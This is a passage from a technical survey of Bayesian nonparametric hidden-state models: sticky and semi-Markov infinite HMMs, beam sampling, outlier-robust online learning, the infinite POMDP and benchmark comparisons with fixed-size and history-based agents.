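Their remedy, the sticky model, adds an extra count κ to each state's probability of following itself:

πᵢ ~ DP(α + κ, (αβ + κδᵢ) / (α + κ))

where δᵢ puts all its weight on state i. In the example above, with the same shared weights, κ = 3 raises the probability of staying in C from 0.55 to 0.74. The original oracle scheme had included a similar bonus, which Teh and colleagues' version left out. Fox and colleagues restored it in a form that standard samplers can handle, and put a prior on it so that the data can determine its size. On data from four fast-switching states, the sticky model inferred a small bias and recovered the states about as quickly as the original model did.

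They then applied the sticky model to recordings of 21 meetings to work out who spoke when, without knowing how many people were present. It mislabeled 17.84% of the time, against 23.91% without stickiness and 18.37% for the best system in a 2007 competition. It beat the competition system only when the sampler ran five times longer on one difficult meeting. With equal runs, its error rate was 19.01%. Stickiness helped little when each speaker's sound had to follow a single bell curve (34.97% against 36.89%). It helped much more when each speaker had a flexible mixture of curves, which makes it harder to tell one varied speaker from several uniform ones.

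A sticky state still has the same chance of ending at every step, so the lengths of its stays follow a geometric distribution. If a state persists with probability 0.98, it lasts 50 steps on average, but 18% of its stays last ten steps or fewer, and the most likely length is one step. This distribution suits meetings, where Fox and colleagues found that the lengths of speaking turns were roughly geometric, but not Morse code, in which a dot and a dash are the same tone and differ only in length.

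Johnson (2012), in *The Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Semi-Markov Model*, gave each state its own distribution of durations and tried the model on Morse code as well as on speaker labeling. Johnson and Willsky (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, developed the approach and its samplers further. On entering a state, the process draws a duration and counts down to zero, and only then moves on. Moves from a state to itself are impossible, so the other probabilities in its row grow to fill the gap:

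π̃ᵢⱼ = πᵢⱼ / (1 − πᵢᵢ) for j ≠ i

Huggins and Wood (2014), in *Infinite Structured Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, note that the process is still Markov if its state is the pair of label and countdown. This makes the state larger, and a designer must also choose a family of duration distributions, a choice the sticky model does not require.

The sticky version is still in use. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) applies it to the emotional states behind successive utterances. The cap on the number of states comes from finding the size at which ordinary hidden Markov models start to do worse, so the procedure still includes comparing fixed sizes.

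### Beam sampling

Gibbs sampling is slow to relabel a long stretch of steps, just as it is slow to split a large cluster. It changes one step at a time, and if states persist, the paths in between are very improbable. For a finite hidden Markov model, *forward filtering–backward sampling* is much better because it draws the entire path at once, but it cannot handle infinitely many states directly. *Beam Sampling for the Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Van Gael, Saatci and colleagues, 2008) shows how to use it without approximating the model. Each sweep has four steps.

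For each time step t, the sampler draws a threshold uₜ uniformly between 0 and πᵢⱼ, the probability of the current path's transition from state i to state j at that step. For this sweep, it excludes every transition at time t whose probability is below uₜ. The probabilities in each row add up to 1, so fewer than 1/uₜ of them can exceed uₜ, and only finitely many paths are left.

Suppose that C's row of transition probabilities is 0.35 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.55 for C and 0.05 for all unseen states together, and that the current path stays in C. Then uₜ lies between 0 and 0.55. If uₜ is 0.2, the path can only go from C to A or stay in C. If uₜ is 0.03, the path can also go to B, and one of the unseen states might have a probability above the threshold. The program therefore adds new states to the model by splitting up the unseen 0.05 until the remainder is smaller than uₜ.

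**Filter forward.** Going from the first observation to the last, the program computes a belief over the states at each step:

p(sₜ | o₁…oₜ, u₁…uₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | sₜ) × Σ p(sₜ₋₁ | o₁…oₜ₋₁, u₁…uₜ₋₁)

where the sum covers only the previous states from which the move to sₜ is still allowed. This is the belief update from the tiger problem, except that the transition probabilities have vanished. The threshold for a move with probability π has density 1/π, which cancels the π. The probabilities still matter, because likely moves pass the threshold more often than unlikely ones.

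The program samples the states backward. It draws the last state from the last belief, then draws each earlier state from the belief at that time, restricted to states that have an allowed move to the state just drawn. Suppose the belief at time t is 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.4 for C, the next state is C, and the threshold has excluded the move from A to C. The program then picks B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.8.

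The program then redraws the parameters using the counts from the new path. It draws row i from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters nᵢⱼ + αβⱼ for each visited state and α times the leftover shared weight for all the others. With the counts in the table above, the parameters for C's row are 1.4, 0.2, 2.2 and 0.2. The path does not show which moves went through the oracle, so the program also samples the number of oracle moves to each state, m₁, …, m_K. It then draws the shared weights from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters m₁, …, m_K and λ, which are 4, 2, 2 and 2 in the example. Finally, it redraws each state's observation parameters, and α and λ if they have priors.

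Filtering takes time proportional to TK² in the worst case, for T steps and K states. In the tests, the beam sampler soon had to consider only a little more than one previous state for each state and step, so its running time was closer to TK, about the same as for Gibbs sampling. On 800 observations from a four-state model that moved through its states almost in a cycle, Van Gael and colleagues' beam sampler found the structure much faster than Gibbs sampling, and a stronger prior on α and λ harmed only the Gibbs sampler. On 4,050 measurements of rock layers from a borehole, beam sampling had found structure after about 10,000 sweeps, but Gibbs sampling had not.

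They also repeated the *Alice* test with 1,000 characters for training and 4,000 for testing. The best conventional model had about 16 states, and the infinite models also settled on about 16 but predicted better. The two samplers did equally well because both had run long enough to converge. The choice of sampler affects how quickly that happens, which can matter a great deal for an agent that has to act in the meantime. They were already adapting the method to models with inputs, which they saw as a route to learning POMDPs.

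Fox and colleagues identified a weakness in beam sampling, which can try a path with an improbable move only if it first draws a low threshold at that step. If the current moves have probability 0.5 and a better path needs three consecutive moves of probability 0.01 each, the chance that all three are allowed in one sweep is 0.02³, or 8 in a million, however strongly the observations favor the better path. Fox and colleagues instead cap the model at L states, more than they expect to need, and filter over all of them. In their comparison, this method converged in far fewer sweeps, but each sweep takes computation proportional to TL².

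The hierarchical prior can still help when the number of states is capped, which makes the model technically finite. In a test on data from a main state surrounded by eight lesser ones, with a cap of 50 states, it consistently used fewer states and predicted new data better than a prior that favored few successors in each row of the transition matrix but shared no weights across rows. The simpler prior could do as well when the states had no popular successors in common, or when the observations identified the states clearly.

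### Learning from a stream of observations

All these samplers sweep repeatedly through a complete record, but an agent needs an updated belief after every observation. Online methods provide this with particles, each of which is one guess at the state path so far, together with its transition counts, shared weights and observation parameters. When an observation arrives, the program weights each particle by how well it predicted the observation, replaces bad particles with copies of good ones, and extends each path by one state using the transition formula from the example above. It does not revise old states, so an early mistake can persist.

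A single faulty reading can cause such a mistake. Suppose C predicts a reading near 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while a new state, about which little is known, predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 10. After a reading of 8, the posterior odds favor a new state over staying in C by about 500 billion to one, even though the prior odds favored C by eleven to one. The model then adds the new state and assigns later observations to it.

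Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, proved that limiting the influence of extreme readings on a state's parameters does not bound their overall effect, because they can still create new states. Their method therefore processes the data in batches of B observations and allows the state to change only between batches. It also gives a reading with a large prediction error a small weight in the batch's total evidence, so that one outlier cannot outweigh the other readings. They proved that the two measures together keep the effect of an outlier bounded, however extreme it is.

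Their main test used 2,500 observations from three persistent regimes, with 100 input variables. About 1% of the observations were outliers, drawn uniformly between −600 and 600.

| Method | Typical forecast error (RMSE) | Share of detected changes that were real | Share of real changes detected | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online model | 101.7 | 55% | 36% | 0.2 |
| Robust parameters only | 103.8 | 53% | 34% | 0.0 |
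| Robust parameters and batches | 46.1 | 96% | 99.6% | 3.4 |
| Beam sampling on the full record | 2.9 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.0 |

The ordinary online model created more than 30 false regimes, whereas the batched one recovered the true three. The forecast error in the last row is not a fair target, because the beam sampler had seen the whole record and assigned extra states to the outliers. Outliers of this size and frequency would by themselves give any forecaster that cannot predict them an RMSE of about 35, so an error of 46.1 is good.

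The gains on real data were smaller. On hourly electricity demand from 2017 to 2020, batching cut the error from 0.57 to 0.47, and the method identified a regime change in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic began to alter demand. On order flow for Microsoft shares, where regimes change quickly, the best batch size was 1, meaning no batching, and all the online versions had practically the same error (0.62).

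Yiu and colleagues also list the batch size as a limitation, because users must set it in advance for each dataset. Larger batches give more protection against outliers but delay the detection of real changes. To limit computation on long streams, the program also caps the number of active states and deletes those it has used rarely or not recently. An agent using such a method could therefore lose what it had learned about a rare but important condition and have to relearn it when the condition returned.

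## The infinite POMDP of 2009

The infinite hidden Markov model can infer the number of hidden states from a sequence of observations, but it has no actions or rewards. Doshi-Velez added both in *The Infinite Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (2009). The motive was partly computational, since an agent that starts with a full set of states spends its early effort planning around uncertainties it cannot yet reduce. The infinite POMDP, or iPOMDP, starts with a small model and adds states as needed to explain the agent's history.

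### Adding actions and rewards

The designer supplies a list of actions, a list of possible observations, a list of possible rewards and a discount factor, but no list of states. The prior then generates a complete world in four steps:

- β ~ stick-breaking with parameter λ. These are the shared weights of the infinite hidden Markov model.
- T(s, a, ·) ~ DP(α, β) for each state s and action a. This is the distribution of the next state.
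- O(s, a, ·) ~ H for each state s and action a. This is the distribution of what the agent observes when action a has brought it to state s.
- R(s, a, ·) ~ H_R for each state s and action a. This is the distribution of the reward for taking action a in state s.

The infinite POMDP differs from the infinite hidden Markov model mainly in giving each state a separate row of transition probabilities for each action. In the tiger problem, the best policy listens about 2.7 times for each door it opens, so a model without actions would average over both and estimate that the tiger stays put about 86% of the time. With a row for each action, the agent can learn that the tiger never moves after a listen and moves half the time after a door opens.

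The drawback is that each row is learned from only part of the data. The shared weights partly compensate, because a state the agent discovers through one action becomes a likely destination under all the others. If the actions are expected to lead to quite different states, a designer could instead draw a separate set of shared weights for each action, an option Doshi-Velez mentions.

Rewards also serve as observations. An agent that opens a door and loses 100 learns that the tiger was behind it. In a standard POMDP the reward is a fixed function of state and action, but here it is random, with a Dirichlet prior over the listed values. In the experiments, the starting count was 1 for every possible observation but only 0.1 for every possible reward. With three possible rewards, seeing one of them once raises its expected probability to 85% (1.1/1.3), compared with 50% if the starting counts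 were 1. The small counts build in the assumption that each state and action has one characteristic reward, and they let the agent learn it from very few trials.

### One state for all the unvisited ones

A world drawn from this prior has infinitely many states, so a program cannot store all of it. But an agent that has taken 500 steps has visited at most 501 states, and for any unvisited state the posterior is the same as the prior. A sampled model therefore needs explicit parameters only for the K states the agent seems to have visited, plus one extra state, s*, that stands for all the others.

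Doshi-Velez (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Approaches for Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Domains*, a doctoral thesis, spells out how to fill in this catch-all state:

- The probability of moving from a visited state s to s* is whatever the visited states leave over, 1 − Σₖ T(s, a, sₖ).
- The probabilities of moving out of s* are the shared weights β.
- The observations and rewards in s* follow the averages of H and H_R.

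In the earlier example of three visited states, an agent in C would move to s* with probability 0.05. From s* it would go to A with probability 0.4 and to B or C with probability 0.2 each, and it would remain among the unseen states with probability 0.2. The result is an ordinary POMDP with K + 1 states, which any standard solver can handle.

This is an approximation, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues call it a heuristic. The correct Bayesian calculation would average over every way the agent might explore and learn about the unseen states, which is intractable. They justify the approximation by arguing that the agent has no data to tell the unseen states apart, and that a large collection of states should behave like its average.

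The averaging has two side effects on planning. The first is that the list of possible rewards affects how willing the agent is to enter unseen states. With equal starting counts, the average reward in s* is the plain average of the listed values. If the list for the tiger problem is −100, −1 and +10, every action in an unseen state earns −30.3 on average, so the planner has reason to avoid unseen states. If the list is −1 and +10, as it would be for a corridor with a prize at the end, the average is +4.5, and unseen states look better than most known ones.

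Second, all actions are equivalent in s* because they share the same average reward, average observations and transitions. In a real new state, the small counts on rewards imply that each action probably has one characteristic reward, so an agent that found a good reward could return to collect it again. The catch-all state leaves out this value of discovery.

### Ten sampled models

As in the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, the agent holds a joint belief over the present state s and the true model m, which never changes. This belief has no closed form, but it splits into two factors:

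p(s, m | history) = p(s | m, history) × p(m | history)

The first factor is easy because, given a model, the agent can update its belief about the state exactly, with the rule from the tiger problem. For the second factor, it uses posterior samples, ten in the experiments. Each sample is a full set of transition, observation and reward probabilities, and the agent keeps an exact belief over that sample's states.

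After every action a and observation o, the agent updates the weight w(m) of each model according to how well that model predicted o:

w′(m) ∝ Pr(o | m, a) × w(m)

The probability on the right averages the model's observation probabilities over its current belief. For example, suppose hearing in the tiger problem is 85% accurate in one model and 60% accurate in another. The models start with equal weights and a belief of 0.5 for each door. The first sound, from the left, has probability 0.5 under both models, so the weights stay the same. A second sound from the left has probability 0.745 under the first model and 0.52 under the second, so the weights become 0.59 and 0.41.

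The agent then averages expected rewards over the models. It cannot average beliefs directly because state 1 in one sampled model may correspond to state 2 in another. After two sounds from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of +6.7 under the first model and −23.8 under the second, for a weighted average of −5.9. The agent therefore does better to keep listening, although it would gain by opening the door now if it were sure of the first model.

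The 2009 rule reweights models using only the observation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues later included the reward, so that models that predict the reward badly also lose weight. In problems like the tiger problem, where a single reward can reveal where the tiger was, this adds substantial information.

Reweighting is fast, but it only changes the relative weights of the agent's ten models, not the models themselves. If one model gives each observation 10% less probability than another does, its relative weight after 100 steps is about 1 in 38,000. One or two models soon have nearly all the weight, even if all ten are poor. The agent therefore replaces all ten from time to time with new, equally weighted models, which it draws by beam sampling on its entire history. Between resamplings, a surprising observation can shift a model's belief toward the catch-all state, but the agent gives the new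 state its own probabilities only when it next resamples.

Adapting the beam sampler took two small changes. The transition counts now depend on the action as well as the state, and at each step the reward depends on the state the agent is leaving, while the observation depends on the state it has reached. In 2009, Doshi-Velez resampled between episodes (complete runs of the task) and ran the sampler for 500 sweeps before using its output. The later experiments resampled after every 100 steps and started each run from the last model of the previous one, which cut the number of preliminary sweeps to 50. In the thesis, Doshi-Velez reports that starting from the previous model was harmful if the agent began doing so too early. A sampler that had settled on a poor explanation of a short history had trouble leaving it, and each new run started from that same explanation.

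The thesis also reports that, in practice, the sampler tended to find one good explanation of the history and explore around it, without moving between very different explanations. A fully mixing sampler would sometimes swap the arbitrary state labels. Ten samples from one neighborhood can be much more alike than ten independent draws from the posterior, and an agent that relies on them will be too sure of its model. The claim that ten samples give a fair estimate also assumes independence. For independent samples, the error in an expected reward is about 1/√10, or 32%, of the spread among the models, and it is larger if the samples are near copies.

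### Searching three steps ahead

To choose an action, the agent first solves each of the ten models separately. Doshi-Velez used point-based value iteration, which finds the best action for a representative set of beliefs instead of all beliefs. The solution for model m gives Qₘ(a, bₘ), the expected discounted reward for taking action a under belief bₘ and acting optimally afterward, assuming m is the true model.

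These ten solutions account for uncertainty about the state but not about the model. To account for model uncertainty, the agent builds a tree from its current belief, branching on each action it might take and each observation it might then receive. At every branch, it updates all ten beliefs and all ten weights. The value Q(a, b) of an action is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterward, as in an ordinary POMDP, but averaged over models as well as states. The tree stops at depth 3.

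A full tree of depth 3 has (|A| × |O|)³ branches at its deepest level. This is 216 for the tiger problem, which has three actions and two observations, and 262,144 for a grid with four actions and 16 observations. Doshi-Velez therefore sampled only a few observations for each action, according to their predicted probabilities, and averaged over them. With two samples per action, the grid's tree would shrink to 512 branches. But an observation with probability 0.1 would be absent from both samples about 81% of the time, so the search often leaves out rare but informative events.

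At the bottom of the tree the agent needs an estimate of everything that comes afterward, and it takes a weighted average of the separate solutions:

Q(a, b) ≈ Σₘ w(m) Qₘ(a, bₘ)

This average is an overestimate unless the models agree. Each Qₘ describes an agent that will act on model m from the next step on, so the average describes an agent that learns which model is true after one step, whatever action it takes. *Learning policies for partially observable environments*, a 1995 paper by Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, used the same shortcut for hidden states, under the name QMDP. Here it applies only to the model, and uncertainty about the state remains.

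The error can be large. Suppose a game ends when the agent opens a door, and two models of it are equally likely. The reward is always behind the left-hand door in one model and always behind the right-hand door in the other, with a tiger behind the remaining door. Listening has a reward of −1, and the sounds are pure noise in both models, so the agent can never find out which model is true. Opening a door gives −45 on average, so the agent does best by listening forever, for a total discounted reward of −20 at γ = 0.95. But an agent that knew the model would listen once and then open the correct door for a reward of 10, so the formula gives listening a value of −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5. Searching three steps ahead before applying the formula lowers this estimate only to 4.4.

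As the agent gains experience, the models converge and the error shrinks. Early on, though, the overestimate weakens the case for experiments, because a planner has no reason to act to gain information that it expects to get anyway. If it takes a long sequence of trials to tell the ten models apart, the tree includes the losses from those trials but not most of the benefit. Doshi-Velez also tried replacing the weighted average with the 80th percentile of the models' estimates, which favors actions whose value is uncertain. This estimate also approaches the true value as the models come to agree.

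*The Infinite Regionalized Policy Representation* (Liu, Liao and Carin, 2011) argues that this way of planning ignores model uncertainty in future steps and so has a limited ability to balance exploration against reward. The objection is right about the bottom of the search tree but too strong about the first three steps, where the search reweights the models after every simulated observation. Even in those steps, the search accounts only for learning which of the ten fixed models predicts best, whereas Ross and colleagues' Bayes-adaptive agent updates its count tables down the tree and so can account for its estimates improving.

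Doshi-Velez's own settings suggest that the search did not explore enough. In the tests on standard problems, the agent took a uniformly random action with probability 0.01 during learning, and with probability 0.05 it chose at random with a preference for higher-value actions. Otherwise it took the best action the search had found. Doshi-Velez explains that the agent needed this randomness because it had so few samples and searched to such a small depth. Only about 6% of actions were random, but exact Bayes-adaptive planning would need none, and it is impossible to tell from the results how much of the learning came from planned exploration and how much from chance.

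### Corridors and a third door

Two small worlds tested whether the agent would add states only when it needed them. Lineworld is a corridor of six cells. The agent starts at the left end and receives a reward of −1 per step and +10 for reaching the right end. Each move succeeds with probability 0.95, and each observation is correct with probability 0.85. The two ends look distinctive, but the four cells between them look the same.

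At first the agent inferred separate states for the ends and lumped the middle into one. Later it settled on six states. The middle cells looked identical, but the time taken to cross them was evidence that they were separate states. If the middle were a single state that the agent left with probability 1/4 on each move, the agent would get from the first middle cell to the goal in one move 25% of the time and need more than four moves 32% of the time. In the real corridor the crossing never takes fewer than four moves, and it takes exactly four with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%. A few crossings are too little evidence to justify the many extra probabilities that four separate states require, but the evidence builds up with every trip.

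Loopworld replaces the plain corridor with a series of loops, so that the agent can take an upper or a lower branch. The two branches look and behave the same. As in the corridor, the number of inferred states grew with experience, but in 50 repeated trials the agent never created separate states for the two branches. Merging them does no harm, because knowing which branch the agent is on would not improve any prediction. The inferred states therefore represent distinctions that help predict the agent's experience, and they need not match physical locations. In both worlds, the agent's final rewards were almost identical to those of the best policy.

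The third illustration, tiger-3, tested whether the agent could adapt to a change. There are three doors, two with tigers (−100) and one with a reward (+10), and listening identifies the good door with probability 0.85. For the first 100 episodes, the reward was always behind door 1 or door 2. The agent's rewards rose steadily and it learned never to open door 3. Then the reward began to appear behind door 3 as well, with probability 0.2. The agent's rewards dipped but soon recovered. When Doshi-Velez and colleagues repeated the experiment, introducing the third door after 750 steps and averaging over ten runs, the number of states in use also rose after the change.

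The agent recovers even though its model assumes that the rules never change. It treats the new situation as a rare event that it happened not to meet in 100 episodes, so its old counts still lower its estimate of how likely that event is. If the reward is behind door 3 in six of the next 30 episodes, the agent will estimate the probability of that at about 6/130, or 5%, when the true value is 20%. But accurate hearing makes up for the poor estimate. If wrong sounds are split evenly between the other two doors, one sound that points to door 3 multiplies the odds in its favor by about 11. An agent that starts from 20% is 97% sure after two such sounds, while one that starts from 5% is 87% sure after two and 99% sure after three. The outdated counts therefore make the agent listen roughly one extra time. Relearning would take longer if the evidence were weaker or the history before the change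 were longer.

### Five standard problems

Doshi-Velez then compared the infinite POMDP with three agents on five problems from the literature. Each agent learned for 200 episodes and then played 100 test episodes with its models fixed. All three rivals had information about the number of states that the infinite POMDP did not have:

- One knew the true number and learned by expectation-maximization (EM), which repeatedly adjusts a single model to fit the data better.
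- One knew the true number and drew posterior samples of models with that many states, using the same path-sampling method that runs inside the beam sampler.
- One used this sampling method with ten times the true number of states, as a cautious designer might.

| Problem | True states | Inferred states | Reward: EM, true number | Reward: sampling, true number | Reward: sampling, ten times as many | Reward: infinite POMDP |
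|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 2.1 | −277 | 0.49 | 4.24 | 4.06 |
| Shuttle | 8 | 2.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Network | 7 | 4.36 | 1,857 | 7,267 | 6,843 | 6,508 |
| Gridworld | 26 | 7.36 | −25 | −51 | −67 | −13 |
| Dialog | 51 | 2 | −3,023 | −1,326 | did not finish | −1,009 |

The infinite POMDP used far fewer states than the true number on every problem except the tiger, where it found about two. It did best on the two largest problems. In gridworld it lost 13 with about seven states, while sampling with the true 26 lost 51 and sampling with 260 lost 67. This is plausible because, with four actions, a model with 26 states has 2,704 transition counts and one with 260 has 270,400, but one with seven has only 196, so 200 episodes provide much more data for each count. These results suggest that knowing the true number of states can be a handicap when data are scarce, since the agent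 has to estimate distinctions that its history does not yet support.

Smaller models also saved time. In gridworld, the agent with the true number of states took 2.5 times as long to train as the infinite POMDP, and the agent with ten times as many took 59 times as long. On the dialog problem, the oversized agent had not finished after several days. But on the tiger problem, EM took 41% of the infinite POMDP's training time, and sampling with the true number of states took 70%. On dialog, EM took 67%.

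The infinite POMDP earned the most reward outright on only two of the five problems. On network, both sampling agents beat it, and the one with the true number of states earned 12% more. The infinite POMDP had inferred 4.36 states when there were seven, so it may have merged states that should have stayed separate. On the tiger problem, it came a close second to the agent with 20 states. The results table has no error margins, so the gap of 0.18 could easily be chance. The agent that knew the tiger problem had two states earned only 0.49, which is more surprising because a two-state model is exactly right and the agent with 20 states used the same method. A sampler with no spare states may get stuck more easily in a bad early assignment of states.

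All four agents earned 10 on the shuttle problem, so their rewards do not distinguish the methods. About two states were enough to match agents that used eight.

The dialog result is the hardest to interpret. In dialog problems the hidden state is usually the task the user wants done, and a model with two states cannot represent dozens of tasks. All the agents that finished lost heavily, and the table has no score for an agent that knew the true model. The infinite POMDP lost the least, possibly by learning a cautious policy that avoided the worst penalties without working out what the user wanted.

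## Comparisons with fixed-size and history-based models, 2010–2015

Doshi-Velez's 2009 tests of the infinite POMDP covered five problems, had no error margins, and compared it only with agents that also reasoned about hidden states. The main controlled test of the model is a larger study by Doshi-Velez and colleagues, which appeared online in 2013 and in print in 2015. It used twelve problems, ran every trial ten times, and also compared the model with agents that don't use hidden states.

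### Twelve problems and nine agents

In each trial the agent took 7,500 steps, in episodes of at most 75 steps. It relearned its models after step 250 and every 100 steps after that. Each time, the researchers ran 50 test episodes with the new models, which they did not add to the agent's experience. These tests measured both how quickly each method learned and its final performance.

The last column of the table below shows how many times an agent would try each action in each state if it could spread its 7,500 steps evenly.

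| Problem | Hidden states | Actions | Observations | Steps per state and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1,250 |
| Network | 7 | 4 | 2 | 268 |
| Shuttle | 8 | 3 | 5 | 313 |
| Cheese | 23 | 4 | 8 | 82 |
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | 16 | 75 |
| Follow | 26 | 5 | 6 | 58 |
| Hallway | 60 | 5 | 21 | 25 |
| Beach | 100 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Rocksample | 257 | 9 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Image | 673 | 5 | 9 | 2.2 |
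| Tag | 870 | 5 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Harvest | 896 | 8 | 7 | 1.0 |

Four of the eight methods compared with the infinite POMDP were hidden-state models of fixed size. Two learned by expectation-maximization (EM) and two by Bayesian sampling, and each pair had one model with the true number of states and one with ten times as many. This design can separate two possible advantages of the infinite POMDP. Comparing EM with sampling at the same size shows the effect of the learning method, and comparing fixed-size sampling with the infinite POMDP shows the effect of not having to specify the number of states.

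The remaining comparison models build their states directly from the history. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum developed in the 1990s, groups histories by how they end. In the tiger problem, "heard left, then heard left again" could be one state and "heard left, then heard right" another. The algorithm looks further back only where this helps to predict future rewards. Because the agent knows its history, it always knows its state and can plan as in an ordinary MDP. Doshi-Velez and colleagues tuned several of U-Tree's settings but limited its tree to a depth of six to save computation.

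### States that the agent can always see

The last three models compared were versions of the new infinite deterministic Markov model (iDMM). Its states are nodes in a network, and the current node, action and observation together determine the next node. Only the observations and rewards are random.

A small network of this kind can solve the tiger problem. Its five nodes, numbered −2 to +2, represent how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on the left than on the right. Hearing "left" at node 0 leads to node +1, and hearing it again leads to +2, where the agent opens the right-hand door and wins 10 with probability 0.97. Opening any door leads back to 0. The agent does not need to update a belief, because its node already summarizes the evidence.

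The drawback is that the network needs a node for every amount of evidence it has to distinguish. If listening becomes less accurate, the best policy requires a larger margin of evidence, and each extra step of margin adds two nodes. A hidden-state model still needs only two states, because updating beliefs with Bayes' rule keeps track of the evidence. However, planning is much easier in a network of visible nodes.

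The iDMM leaves the number of nodes open by means of a Pitman–Yor prior, the variant of the Dirichlet process with a longer tail of rare clusters. In one version, the prior generates a network as follows:

- T̄ ~ PY(c₀, d₀, H). This is a distribution over next nodes that the whole network shares.
- T̄ₒ ~ PY(c₁, d₁, T̄) for each observation o.
- T̄ₒₐ ~ PY(c₂, d₂, T̄ₒ) for each observation o and action a.
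- δ(s, a, o) ~ T̄ₒₐ for each node s. This single draw fixes the next node.

Here each c is a concentration parameter, each d is a discount, and H generates the nodes with their reward distributions. All the nodes draw from the same T̄ₒₐ, so the same action and observation tend to lead to the same next node from any node. This version treats the latest observation as a better guide to the next node than the latest action, which suits a robot with good sensors and unreliable motors. Another version gives priority to the action, which suits problems in which some actions reset the world to a known condition. A third splits each step in two, with the action leading to an intermediate node and the observation leading on from there, so neither takes priority.

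To learn a network, the program picks one link, proposes a new destination for it, and compares the probability of the agent's whole experience under the old and new networks. If it changes the link from node +1 to node +2 in the tiger network to lead to node 0, for example, it has to reassign many later steps in the history and may need to draw new links from the prior. Beam sampling avoids much of this difficulty in the infinite POMDP by redrawing the whole path of hidden states at once.

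### Why the researchers expected more of the iDMM

Earlier results had favored models with deterministic links. In 2010, Pfau, Bartlett and Wood's *Probabilistic Deterministic Infinite Automata* introduced the model that the iDMM extends with actions and rewards. The researchers trained it on 100 sentences from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and measured its perplexity on 50 others. Perplexity is the number of equally likely characters that would leave a predictor just as uncertain, so lower is better. The infinite automaton scored 5.13 and a hidden Markov model trained by EM scored 7.89, even though they had chosen the hidden Markov model's size by its performance on the test sentences. On mouse DNA the gap was much smaller, 3.72 against 3.76.

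*Constructing States for Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmud, 2010) had already added actions and rewards to networks of this kind, though with a different prior. On three mazes, Mahmud's agent started much more slowly than McCallum's Utile Suffix Memory, a relative of U-Tree, but eventually did about as well. Mahmud's agent averaged 45, 68 and 91 states, while Utile Suffix Memory used 205, 232 and 624.

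Mahmud also devised the harvesting task that became the largest problem in the benchmark study. The agent grows several crops, each of which must pass through several phases. An action meant for one crop advances it with probability 0.7 and some other crop with probability 0.3, and the observation is which crop advanced. A ripe crop spoils if the agent doesn't harvest it in the next step. Each action gives a reward of −1 and each harvest gives a reward of 5. The agent has to remember the phase of every crop, and a crop's last change may have happened any number of steps ago, so no fixed length of recent history is enough. Mahmud's agent clearly beat the suffix method on all three sizes of the task.

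In the benchmark study, however, the infinite POMDP beat all three versions of the iDMM on every problem. Doshi-Velez and colleagues write that this surprised them. The iDMM often did better than U-Tree, but it learned more slowly than the hidden-state models. The choice of problems only partly explains the gap. Many of the benchmarks were designed with hidden states in mind, but Cheese and Harvest were first used to demonstrate history-based methods.

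Pfau and colleagues' earlier result on text is also weaker evidence for the iDMM than it looks. The hidden Markov model that performed worse there had learned by EM, and in the benchmark study, agents that learned by EM did worse than agents with the same number of hidden states that learned by sampling. The text comparison also tested the prediction of a fixed sequence, whereas an agent's actions determine what data it gets.

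Doshi-Velez and colleagues suspect that the iDMM needs a better learning algorithm, comparable to the beam sampler. They tried several alternatives, including changing many links at a time and starting from a loosened version of the problem, and all performed about the same. The comparison is also confounded by how the agents chose actions. The infinite POMDP searched ahead over ten models, while the iDMM agent picked one of its sampled networks at random, according to the weights, and took the best action in that network. The study's second experiment suggests that this difference mattered little, but it did not include the iDMM.

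### Rewards, running time and memory

The infinite POMDP and Bayesian sampling given the true number of states had very similar learning curves in gridworld, and often similar rewards elsewhere. This corrects the impression left by the 2009 results, in which the agent that knew the number of states did much worse in gridworld. With ten trials, inferring the number of states worked about as well as knowing it, which is a good result because nobody would know the number in a real application.

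The larger gap was between sampling and EM. EM can get stuck at a local optimum. On the tiger problem, it soon settled on never opening a door, which gives a total reward of −75 in a 75-step episode, and it finished last. Most of the infinite POMDP's advantage over EM therefore comes from Bayesian sampling rather than the unlimited number of states.

The agents with ten times the true number of states were less consistent. This is a little surprising for the sampling agent, which Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe as a truncated infinite POMDP. If the starting counts are small enough, spare states in such a model should stay nearly empty and do little harm. Planning may be part of the explanation, since the solver used 500 sample beliefs per model whether the model had 20 states or 260.

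Every method did badly on the largest problems, and the methods differed most clearly on the small and medium ones. Judging from the table of problems, agents may have had too little data on the largest ones. In Harvest, an agent has about one step for each combination of state and action, which is far too few to learn where each action leads. A prior that favors few states lets the agent merge states and pool their data, but in these problems it would have to merge hundreds of states without losing the distinctions that matter for reward.

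Inferring the number of states also saved computation. The infinite POMDP usually inferred fewer states than the true number and ran faster per step than sampling with the true number. Most of the saving came early in training, while its models were still small. EM and U-Tree were generally faster but collected much less reward. The times for the iDMM are hard to compare because its learning code was in Java and the rest was in optimized Matlab.

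Some methods could not run on the larger problems within 3 gigabytes of memory. The sampling agent with ten times the true number of states ran only on the six smallest problems, up to Follow. For Harvest, it would need 8,960 states, and a full table of transition probabilities for eight actions would have 642 million entries. At eight bytes per entry, one model would take about 5 gigabytes, and the agent needs ten models.

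Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that the infinite POMDP is most useful when the agent must learn while it acts, has little data and has no obvious description of its world to start from. All the methods improved with experience, and a designer with a large batch of recorded data could instead compare models of different sizes on held-out data. Specific knowledge of the problem also works better than a general prior. The tiger agent learned much faster when the accuracy of listening was the only unknown.

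### Six ways to choose an action

The second experiment kept the learning methods fixed and varied the rule for choosing actions. It tested six rules on tiger and gridworld with each of three learners: the infinite POMDP, sampling with the true number of states, and EM. Below, Qₘ(a) is the expected future reward of action a under model m, and w(m) is the weight of that model.

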